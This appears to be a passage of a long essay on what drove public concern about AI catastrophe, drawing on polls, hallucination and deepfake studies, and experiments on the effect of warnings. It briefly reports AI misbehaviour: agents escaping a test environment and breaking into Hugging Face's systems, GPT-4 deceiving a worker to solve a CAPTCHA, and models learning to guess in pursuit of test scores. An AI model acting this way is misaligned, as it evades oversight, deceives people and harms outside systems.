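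Hallucination also resembles the older worry about machines with the wrong goals. Developers wanted truthful answers but rewarded answers that scored well on tests, and the models learned to guess. The program that circles a racing course collecting coins has the same fault on a smaller scale. But the argument for catastrophe depends on a fault that people can't find or fix in time. A sceptic could fairly say that people noticed hallucination, and that Kalai and colleagues propose a simple fix, which is to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty.

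### What seeing errors does to trust

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to rely on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

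Similarly, a few mistakes could have made people underrate ChatGPT even if it usually answered well. But the participants were deciding whether to rely on a program, which is different from deciding whether it is dangerous. People can refuse to rely on something because they expect it to cause harm.

In a more recent survey, one participant saw a chatbot's mistakes as the danger itself. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) asked 960 Americans in August 2025 about situations in which an imaginary chatbot might fail, including cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. The participant had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so in this case, because it makes mistakes and "It could be life and death."

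Overall, though, participants were much more positive than fearful. More than half (54.8%) of their explanations of their views of AI's capabilities contained only praise. Regular exposure to mistakes evidently didn't spoil most users' good opinion of chatbots, though people who found the errors intolerable may have stopped using them. Participants also tended to judge physical harms, such as injury and death, less likely than other harms. Li and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect reality, since physical harms were the least common type in public reports of AI incidents.

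### Mistakes that users miss

An error can lower someone's opinion of a chatbot only if they notice it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five downloadable models 142 factual questions. When the questions were clear, 39.1% of the answers were wrong. When the researchers removed a necessary detail from each question, leaving ones like "Of which tribe was this chief?", the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

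Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". A reader who was shown one right answer and one wrong one, and guessed that the less certain-sounding one was wrong, would be correct about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

The error rates overstate how often the best chatbots of 2026 make mistakes in ordinary use. Sadi and colleagues did not test the leading companies' closed models, and they turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest setting in the models they did test. Some of the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, and 14 referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. The models' lack of hedging is more relevant to this question, because it would hide errors from users even if errors were much rarer.

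The models also did worse on specialist subjects, getting 57.4% of answers wrong compared with 34% on general ones. A doctor who tests a chatbot on medicine may therefore see more errors than someone asking about geography, and may also recognise more of them. A patient who asks the same questions gets the same errors but might still be impressed. If mistakes make people sceptical of catastrophe, the effect should be strongest among experts who test chatbots in their own fields.

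Even frequent users seem to miss many problems in chatbots' answers. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 frequent users who spent two weeks with a browser tool in which a second AI model flagged possible problems in a chatbot's answers, including hallucination and overconfidence. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of potential harms, although this did not clearly change how they behaved. One wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". The second model could raise false alarms, so greater awareness doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate view.

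Many people now know about hallucinations. When Li and colleagues described an everyday use of a chatbot and asked what could go wrong, 26.7% of the answers mentioned them without prompting. More participants probably knew about them, since someone can know about hallucinations and think of another problem first. One participant, though, considered AI "non biased and fact based". The public as a whole may know less than the participants, 85% of whom had used ChatGPT, compared with about a third of American adults at the time.

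Neither Li and colleagues nor Elangovan and colleagues tested whether noticing errors changes people's belief in catastrophe, and the 2015 experiments were about reliance on forecasts. Chatbots' mistakes plausibly held concern down in 2023, but none of these studies measured the effect. The decline in Americans' fear of extinction after April 2023 is consistent with that explanation, but also with fading novelty.

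Researchers could test the effect of chatbots' mistakes directly by randomly assigning people to give a chatbot either tasks it does well or tasks it often fails, then asking both groups when they expect AGI and how likely they think extinction is. If mistakes mainly make AI look weak, the group given the harder tasks should give later dates and lower probabilities. If mistakes also make AI look hard to control, that group might expect AGI later but think extinction is just as likely.

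## What did fake images and voices add?

ChatGPT's users missed many of its mistakes, and in the spring of 2023 many people saw a picture of the Pope without realizing that AI had made it. Synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio or video) let people encounter the new technology without using it themselves. If seeing what AI could produce was enough to make its dangers feel real, these fakes could have alarmed some of the four in five American adults who had never used ChatGPT.

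### Trump, the Pope and the Pentagon

On 20 March, six days after GPT-4's release, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested on Twitter. The pictures showed officers pulling Trump to the pavement. Higgins had made them with Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. Trump had called for protests two days before the post, which Hyperallergic reported had 4.9 million views within days. Higgins wrote in the same thread that the images were AI-generated, and he told Fortune (2023) that he had meant no harm. He said he was locked out of Midjourney afterwards.

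That Friday Pablo Xavier, a 31-year-old construction worker from the Chicago area, made an image of Pope Francis in a white designer puffer coat. My Modern Met's *Photo of Pope Francis Wearing a Stylish Puffer Jacket* reported that he shared it with a Facebook group for AI art and then on Reddit. Millions of Twitter users saw it over the weekend, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. The science communicator Hank Green polled people online, and nearly half of the 240,000 who answered said they had believed it was real. Poynter (2023), which reported the poll, thought the Trump pictures had fooled fewer people. An informal poll can't measure how gullible the public is, but this one shows that the image fooled a great many people.

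The third fake had a small financial effect. On 22 May an image of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread on Twitter, with a claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The New Arab (2023) reported that the earliest tweet the news agency AFP could find came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. Another account that posted the image looked like a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dipped 0.29% below its Friday close and then recovered, according to Business Today (2023). The local fire department and the police force that guards the Pentagon announced that nothing had happened.

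In an Associated Press fact check, Marcelo (2023) cited experts who saw signs of AI in the picture. But the false claim and the convincing account may have contributed more to the market dip than AI did. An old photograph of a fire, posted the same way, might have had a similar effect.

### Experience without use

Survey figures suggest that more Americans had seen AI images than had used ChatGPT, though not by a huge margin. In a YouGov poll of 2,000 American adults on 24 and 25 March, just as the Pope image was spreading, 27% had seen AI artwork. By July, 18% had used ChatGPT. The true audience for AI images was probably larger than the poll found, because people who thought the Pope image was real would not have counted it as AI artwork. News reports about the fakes reached others.

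Someone who believed the picture of the well-dressed Pope thought it was a real photograph. They learned that AI was involved only when a friend or a news report told them, so even this kind of experience depended partly on what other people said.

Once people knew they had been fooled, though, they had experienced a minor form of the harm, unlike most chatbot users. If Elke Weber's theory is right, fakes should therefore have made people worry about AI more than chatbots did, but the worry should have been about deception. Higgins and Xavier each chose what to make and why, and Midjourney produced what they asked for. Their pictures showed what people could do with AI, but gave hardly any evidence about whether a more capable machine would resist its makers.

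People may feel differently about making a fake than about being fooled by one. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?*, a study of American focus groups, found that people who had taken a class called Make a Fake were generally positive about the technology. One had joined "to kind of get up close and personal with these tools". People who sign up for such a class probably like technology already, so the class may not have caused their optimism.

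### Which worry was more common?

Americans worried much more about deception than about extinction. In August 2023 YouGov asked about 15 possible results of AI. Misleading audio and video deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of people) ranked first, with 60% very concerned, followed by propaganda at 55%. Yan, Morrow and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults the same month about misinformation in the coming presidential election (*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, 2025).

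| Worry | Date in 2023 | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | August | 60% | At least 67% |
| AI misinformation in the 2024 election | August | 45% | 83% |
| AI ending the human race | April | 19% | 46% |
| AI ending the human race | November | 18% | 43% |

The polls used different questions and samples, so small differences between rows mean little. But about three times as many people were very concerned about deepfakes as about extinction, a gap far too large for wording to explain.

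Yan and colleagues also compared people who had used a generative AI tool, about a third of the sample, with those who had not. The two groups were almost equally worried about election misinformation, though the researchers had expected users to be calmer. How often people came across news about AI mattered more. Each step up a seven-step scale of self-reported exposure multiplied the odds of being concerned by 1.28, which would raise the share concerned from 83% to between 86% and 87%. People who got AI news from television were also more likely to worry, especially if they were over 65.

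The survey can't show that news coverage caused the worry, since worried people may look for more news. With 83% already concerned, using AI tools could hardly have raised the figure much. Still, it is one of the few surveys from 2023 that measured both AI use and news exposure, and the result supports news coverage over use as the explanation for the concern.

Some people also expected trouble from AI fakes because of their experience with other technology, without needing to see one. NewsNation's *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024* quoted Rosa Rangel, a 66-year-old Texan who had seen a lot of "lies" on social media in 2020 and expected AI to make things worse. White House officials drew the same comparison.

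Fake voices were less publicly documented than fake images in 2023. The best-known political use after Senator Blumenthal's demonstration came in January 2024, when calls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Those calls came too late to contribute to the 2023 rise in concern.

### Older people feared fakes, younger people feared extinction

In August 2023, 69% of US adults aged 65 and over were very concerned about deepfakes, compared with 60% of all adults, according to Statista's *Concerns among adults in the United States about spread of artificial intelligence* (2023). But older adults were less concerned than younger ones about extinction. In YouGov's second April poll, 30% of adults aged 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 60% of those under 30.

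Older people are more concerned about deepfakes, and they were also more concerned when Pew Research Center asked a general question about AI in daily life. This suggests that the 14-point rise in concern Pew recorded in 2023 was mostly about ordinary harms. If fear of extinction had driven the rise, young people would probably have been the most concerned group, but they were the least concerned.

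The April poll also has a result that supports the popular explanation. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This gap is much bigger than the one in Morning Consult's poll the same month. Frequent users were no more worried about nuclear weapons than non-users (70% and 69%), so they weren't simply more anxious about everything.

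Age probably explains much of the gap, because young people used AI more. They were also more worried than older people about extinction from asteroids and alien invasion, by about the same margin as for AI, and ChatGPT can't be the reason for that. Still, taken together with Yan and colleagues' survey, the results link AI use to fear of extinction but not to fear of misinformation. That is roughly what we would expect if chatbots made people think about powerful machines, while the news made everyone think about fakes.

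### How the two worries became mixed

Many surveys asked about "AI" without specifying what kind. In August 2023, YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) asked people which type first came to mind. The most common answer was robotic automation (20%), followed by text generators (13%) and customer support chatbots (10%). Only 5% chose image generators, even though fake images had gone viral that spring. Polls on worry about "AI" therefore combine answers from people thinking of different technologies, such as robots, text generators and image generators.

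Even questions that seem to be about catastrophe can be vague. Reason reported a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in which 61% believed AI could threaten the future of civilisation. One respondent might have been imagining human extinction, and another a country where nobody can trust a recording.

The pause letter attracted people worried about deception as well as people worried about catastrophe. It included the question, quoted by Brookings, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Yet many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were thinking of misinformation and fraud. Biden's executive order in October also combined the two worries, placing a clause on loss of control among measures against fakes. Counting the letter's signatures or the order's pages as evidence of fear of catastrophe would therefore include a good deal of worry about deception.

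### Does one worry predict the other?

People who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others. For *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, including misinformation, scams and superintelligence. Misinformation ranked first. All the concerns correlated positively with each other, and the average correlation was 0.48, so one worry accounts for about 23% of the variation in another (0.48²).

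This moderate link is an average of 120 pairs, many of them unrelated to catastrophe. Some of it may come from people who give similar answers to every question on a page. It would also appear if some people were more prone to worry in general, without any one worry leading to another. So a person who feared deepfakes in 2023 was probably somewhat more likely than their neighbour to fear extinction, but not necessarily because of the deepfakes.

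Within each age group, the people most worried about fakes may also be the most worried about extinction, even if pensioners as a whole fear fakes more than students do and fear extinction less.

### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics thought the two worries competed. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers the editorial.

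Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second was half American and half British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. For consistency, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

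Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people rate AI as more capable of those harms too, by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

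In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop, so the second result may have been due to chance. Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiments.

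The participants also answered immediately after reading, in 2024, when many had presumably already heard the warnings. *Nature*'s complaint was partly about what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at that wider debate and judged the claim of distraction largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction.

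The reverse question, whether news of deepfakes makes people fear extinction, matters more for the history of 2023. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help answer it because one group read only about immediate risks, but their article gives estimates only for the effects of the extinction headlines. They found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so people evidently distinguish between the two. That makes it less likely that a fake image of the Pope would make people fear extinction without some further argument.

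### What people wanted done about fakes

The timing gives little evidence that the fakes raised belief in catastrophe. The Pentagon image appeared between YouGov's April and November polls on extinction, and concern was slightly lower in November. The Trump and Pope images appeared within days of GPT-4's release and the pause letter, so no poll can separate their effect from that of those events.

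In YouGov's August poll, 78% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. In October, AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* found that 66% wanted the federal government to ban AI content with false or misleading images from political ads, and 65% wanted technology companies to label all content made with their AI tools. These majorities included people from both parties, and the two AP-NORC proposals concern fakes.

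Neither poll has a comparable figure from before March 2023, so it is harder to show that the fakes created this support. In April, 57% supported a six-month pause in some AI development when YouGov worded the question neutrally. Support was similar in June and 57% again in August, so the Pentagon image doesn't seem to have changed it. People also disagreed about how AI should be regulated. In a Morning Consult poll that Axios (2023) reported in September, a third thought nobody could regulate AI effectively, more than the 26% who favoured a new federal agency.

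Fake images and voices most likely helped by giving people who already distrusted AI or social media something specific to ask for, such as labels on fake pictures. Voters could understand what a label would do. But labels would not slow the training of more powerful models, and people could support them without having considered whether such a model might escape control.

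## Could warnings and arguments have done it alone?

In May 2023, people could learn from television that Geoffrey Hinton was afraid of AI, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. The main rival to the popular explanation is that most people became concerned because scientists, company leaders and journalists told them AI was dangerous. On this view, chatbots mainly gave those speakers an occasion and an audience. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2019 argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' public statements can make people more aware of threats like extinction, and that this awareness may come more from those statements than from actual incidents. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests another explanation that doesn't depend on use: ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and people worried because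 companies were developing AI faster.

A third view combines the two explanations. Using a chatbot may have made people believe the warnings when they heard them, even if it didn't worry them by itself.

If using ChatGPT was enough to raise concern about AI risk, concern should have risen over the winter, while ChatGPT was spreading. If warnings were enough, it should have risen after March, among users and non-users alike. If use made the warnings believable, it should also have risen after March, but mostly among users.

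### Winter or spring?

ChatGPT spread quickly over the winter, before any of the year's famous warnings. Monmouth University Poll (2023) surveyed 805 American adults by telephone from 26 to 30 January and found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% when it asked the same question in April 2015. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. Answers about jobs and quality of life hardly changed.

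The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement can't have caused a rise that had already happened by January. ChatGPT could have contributed, since 60% of respondents had heard of it or similar products, but the rise could have happened at any time in those eight years. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, which is some evidence against the idea that the winter's news about ChatGPT had frightened people.

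In Monmouth's poll, worry was highest among people aged 55 and over (61%) and lowest among those under 35 (46%). YouGov's online poll in April found the reverse, so it is risky to infer from people's ages which danger they had in mind that year.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asked Americans in an open question to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many mentioned AI, robots or computers. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of five surveys, three from this period. The table shows them alongside the other dated polls.

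| Poll | Before the pause letter | Soon after a major warning | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, US: worried about a threat to human existence | 44% (April 2015), 55% (January 2023) | – | – |
| Observatory, US: mentions AI unprompted | 7% (December 2022) | 12% (April 2023) | 15% (April 2024) |
| YouGov, Britain: picks AI as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (around June 2023) | – |
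| YouGov, US: concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |

The Observatory's April survey followed both ChatGPT's rapid growth and the pause letter, so it can't separate their effects. The next twelve months included Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, but the share rose by only three points, which could be chance in samples of about 300. Concern in YouGov's American polls was no higher in November than in April. If warnings caused the concern, the first one seems to have caused most of it, or else the effect of the later ones had faded by November.

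In the British poll, YouGov let people choose up to three causes of extinction, and AI was the only one to gain. But the share who thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime did not rise, so some people may have put AI in place of another danger without becoming more afraid of extinction overall. Support for government contingency plans against AI did rise, however, by 20 points in a year to 64%.

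### What a single article can do

In December 2022, the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online and had each read one article or watch one video about AI and extinction. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The material included a CNN video about a warning from Stephen Hawking, who had died in 2018, and a 500-word Vox summary of the argument. ChatGPT was only weeks old, so most participants can't have used it much. Old arguments could evidently persuade people with little or no experience of chatbots. They may have had little effect before 2023 mainly because few people had heard them.

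The Observatory's second round, in April 2023, tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Average concern about extinction from AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. *The Economist* and a CNN interview with Stuart Russell had the largest effects, and two Fox News items had the smallest. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the more effective outlets, compared with about 58% for Fox. This fits the idea that trusted messengers matter, but only 50 people saw each item, and the items differed in content as well as source.

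Neither of the Observatory's rounds had a control group. People who answer the same question twice within minutes, with an alarming article in between, can easily guess which way their answer is expected to move. A commenter on Otto's summary warned that the recruitment site's users are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are more reliable because they were randomised. Their extinction headlines moved answers by 6% or 7% of the scale's width, near the low end of the 7% to 15% range in the Observatory's second round.

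A warning that persuades only a small share of its audience can still raise national concern if enough people hear it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people who hear a warning become newly concerned, as do one in ten who use a chatbot. A warning that reaches 80% of adults would then raise national concern by eight percentage points, while a chatbot used by 18% would raise it by less than two.

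However, people can believe a warning without acting on it or making it a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. One proposed reason is that people cannot connect extinction messages to their own lives. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

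### A book event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

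*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys that 89 people completed both before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, then rated their confidence in that answer and their agreement with the extinction statement. After the event, they also reported how much they had already known about the argument.

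The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which looks like a large jump because the ranges were wide. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People also became slightly more confident in their estimates.

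| Heard of the argument before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, although before the event their estimates were similar to everyone else's. If the same was true in 2023, the warnings should have had the most effect on people who had never heard the argument, who far outnumbered those who had. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people.

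This was an unusual audience. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree after an hour of discussion. Nearly everyone there had presumably used a chatbot by 2026, but the surveys didn't cover chatbot use, so they can't show whether the same talk would have persuaded people who had never used one.

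### Frightened users on Reddit

*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 on two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who felt addicted to chatbots. One user was "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk, and panicked about dying young. Another was disturbed that GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, which the user can only have read or heard about.

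Heavy users described different troubles, such as relapses and guilt, and one had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Sadness and disgust were strongest in posts about such dependence, while fear was strongest in posts about losing control of AI and about technical safety. Zhu and colleagues conclude that hearing speculation about AI risk is enough to make some people panic, especially younger ones.

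Part of this contrast comes from the choice of forums, since people join an addiction forum to discuss addiction. The researchers also used language models to sort the posts, and they do not claim to show what caused anyone's fear. One user does seem to have reasoned from a chatbot's behaviour to a wider danger, worrying that a system whose instinct was to "catalog my weaknesses" might use people instead of helping them once it had more power.

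### Italy's month without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to the way OpenAI handled personal data. The block began nine days after the date on the pause letter and ended three days before Hinton announced his resignation. Italians could therefore hear the first big warning of the year while they couldn't easily use the chatbot.

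*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, explains that Italy's block of ChatGPT is useful to researchers because it came without warning and for privacy reasons rather than economic ones. The paper uses the block to study financial markets. Others have studied programmers' output and what people posted about the block, but nobody appears to have compared fear of AI catastrophe in Italy with fear in similar countries during the month of the block.

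Such a comparison would probably have shown little. Italians had already had four months to try ChatGPT, and some got around the block. If 3% of Italian adults would otherwise have tried it for the first time that April, and trying it raised concern among them by 20 points, the block would have lowered national concern by 0.6 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. News of the block may also have raised concern by making ChatGPT seem more dangerous.

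Countries where OpenAI never offered ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, would allow a longer comparison, but nobody seems to have used surveys there to test whether using ChatGPT caused fear of catastrophe. The results would be hard to interpret. These countries' governments control much of the news, so people there may have missed the warnings as well as the chatbot, and some would have used local chatbots instead.

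### The summer of 2026

By 2026, using AI was routine. In June and July, 79% of the Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had used or interacted with it in the past month. Heavy users made up 34%, down slightly from 38% in February and March. If new use were the main cause of concern, concern should have risen little in 2026.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and company leaders called for slower development. Most people learned of these events from the news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed reports of the companies' calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

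The share of Americans who mentioned AI unprompted as an extinction threat rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in the Observatory's latest survey, taken after what it calls the "rogue AI summer". The rise is larger than chance would usually produce and is the largest between any two of the group's surveys. The Observatory suspects that the summer's incidents and faster progress in AI caused the rise, but offers this as an impression.

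Other polls that autumn give a level without a matching earlier figure:

- In a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September, 17% of American adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk that it would (The Blaze's *Poll* (2026)).
- Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).
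- In October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

Hacking ranked above job losses in the October poll, as one might expect after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into computers.

These polls can't separate the effects of the break-in and the September warnings. The Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest, because it also ran in August, after the break-in but before the resignation. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, which could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. Fear of extinction had also begun to rise again long before that summer. YouGov (2025) found that it rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, while ChatGPT was gaining users quickly, so using it may have played some part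 then.

Comparing liberals and conservatives is a better test. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Differences in chatbot use are unlikely to explain the gap, since in the Annenberg survey 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, and the two parties had almost equal shares of heavy users. More likely, the two groups heard different things or trusted different people. President Trump, for example, had called the warnings a "hoax".

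The gap is smaller on some questions. Equal shares of left- and right-wing voters in the Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News reported that views in its poll didn't closely follow party lines.

### Did use make the warnings believable?

The events of 2026 show that concern can rise without a surge of new users, but they also fit the combined explanation. Someone who had watched a chatbot write working code would probably find it easier to believe that AI agents had broken into a company. Most Americans had some experience of this kind by then, so the polls can't show how they would have reacted without it.

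The evidence from 2023 gives less support to the idea that people needed to use a chatbot before they could take the warnings seriously. If they did, concern should have risen much less among people over 65, hardly any of whom had used ChatGPT, but it rose at least as much as in any other age group. That was concern about AI in general, and extinction may have been harder to believe in without first-hand experience. But the Observatory's participants in December 2022 raised their estimates of extinction after a single article or video, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT for long. This version of the combined explanation fits Yoshua Bengio, who knew the argument long before he tried ChatGPT, but probably not most of the public.

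The combined explanation fits better if people only needed to know that such chatbots existed and impressed others. Ezra Klein took AI developers' fears more seriously once he could point to working systems, but he did not describe using them. Hawking's warnings had reached the public years earlier, before there was a famous chatbot, and many Americans were already worried then. So ChatGPT could have added only a limited amount of concern, whether people used it or just heard of it.

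An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to get a chatbot session, a warning, both or neither. If the warning alone raised concern by five points, the chatbot alone by none, and the two together by 15, then using the chatbot would have made the warning more persuasive. Schmidt and colleagues tested only the chatbot, and Hoes and Gilardi tested only the warnings.
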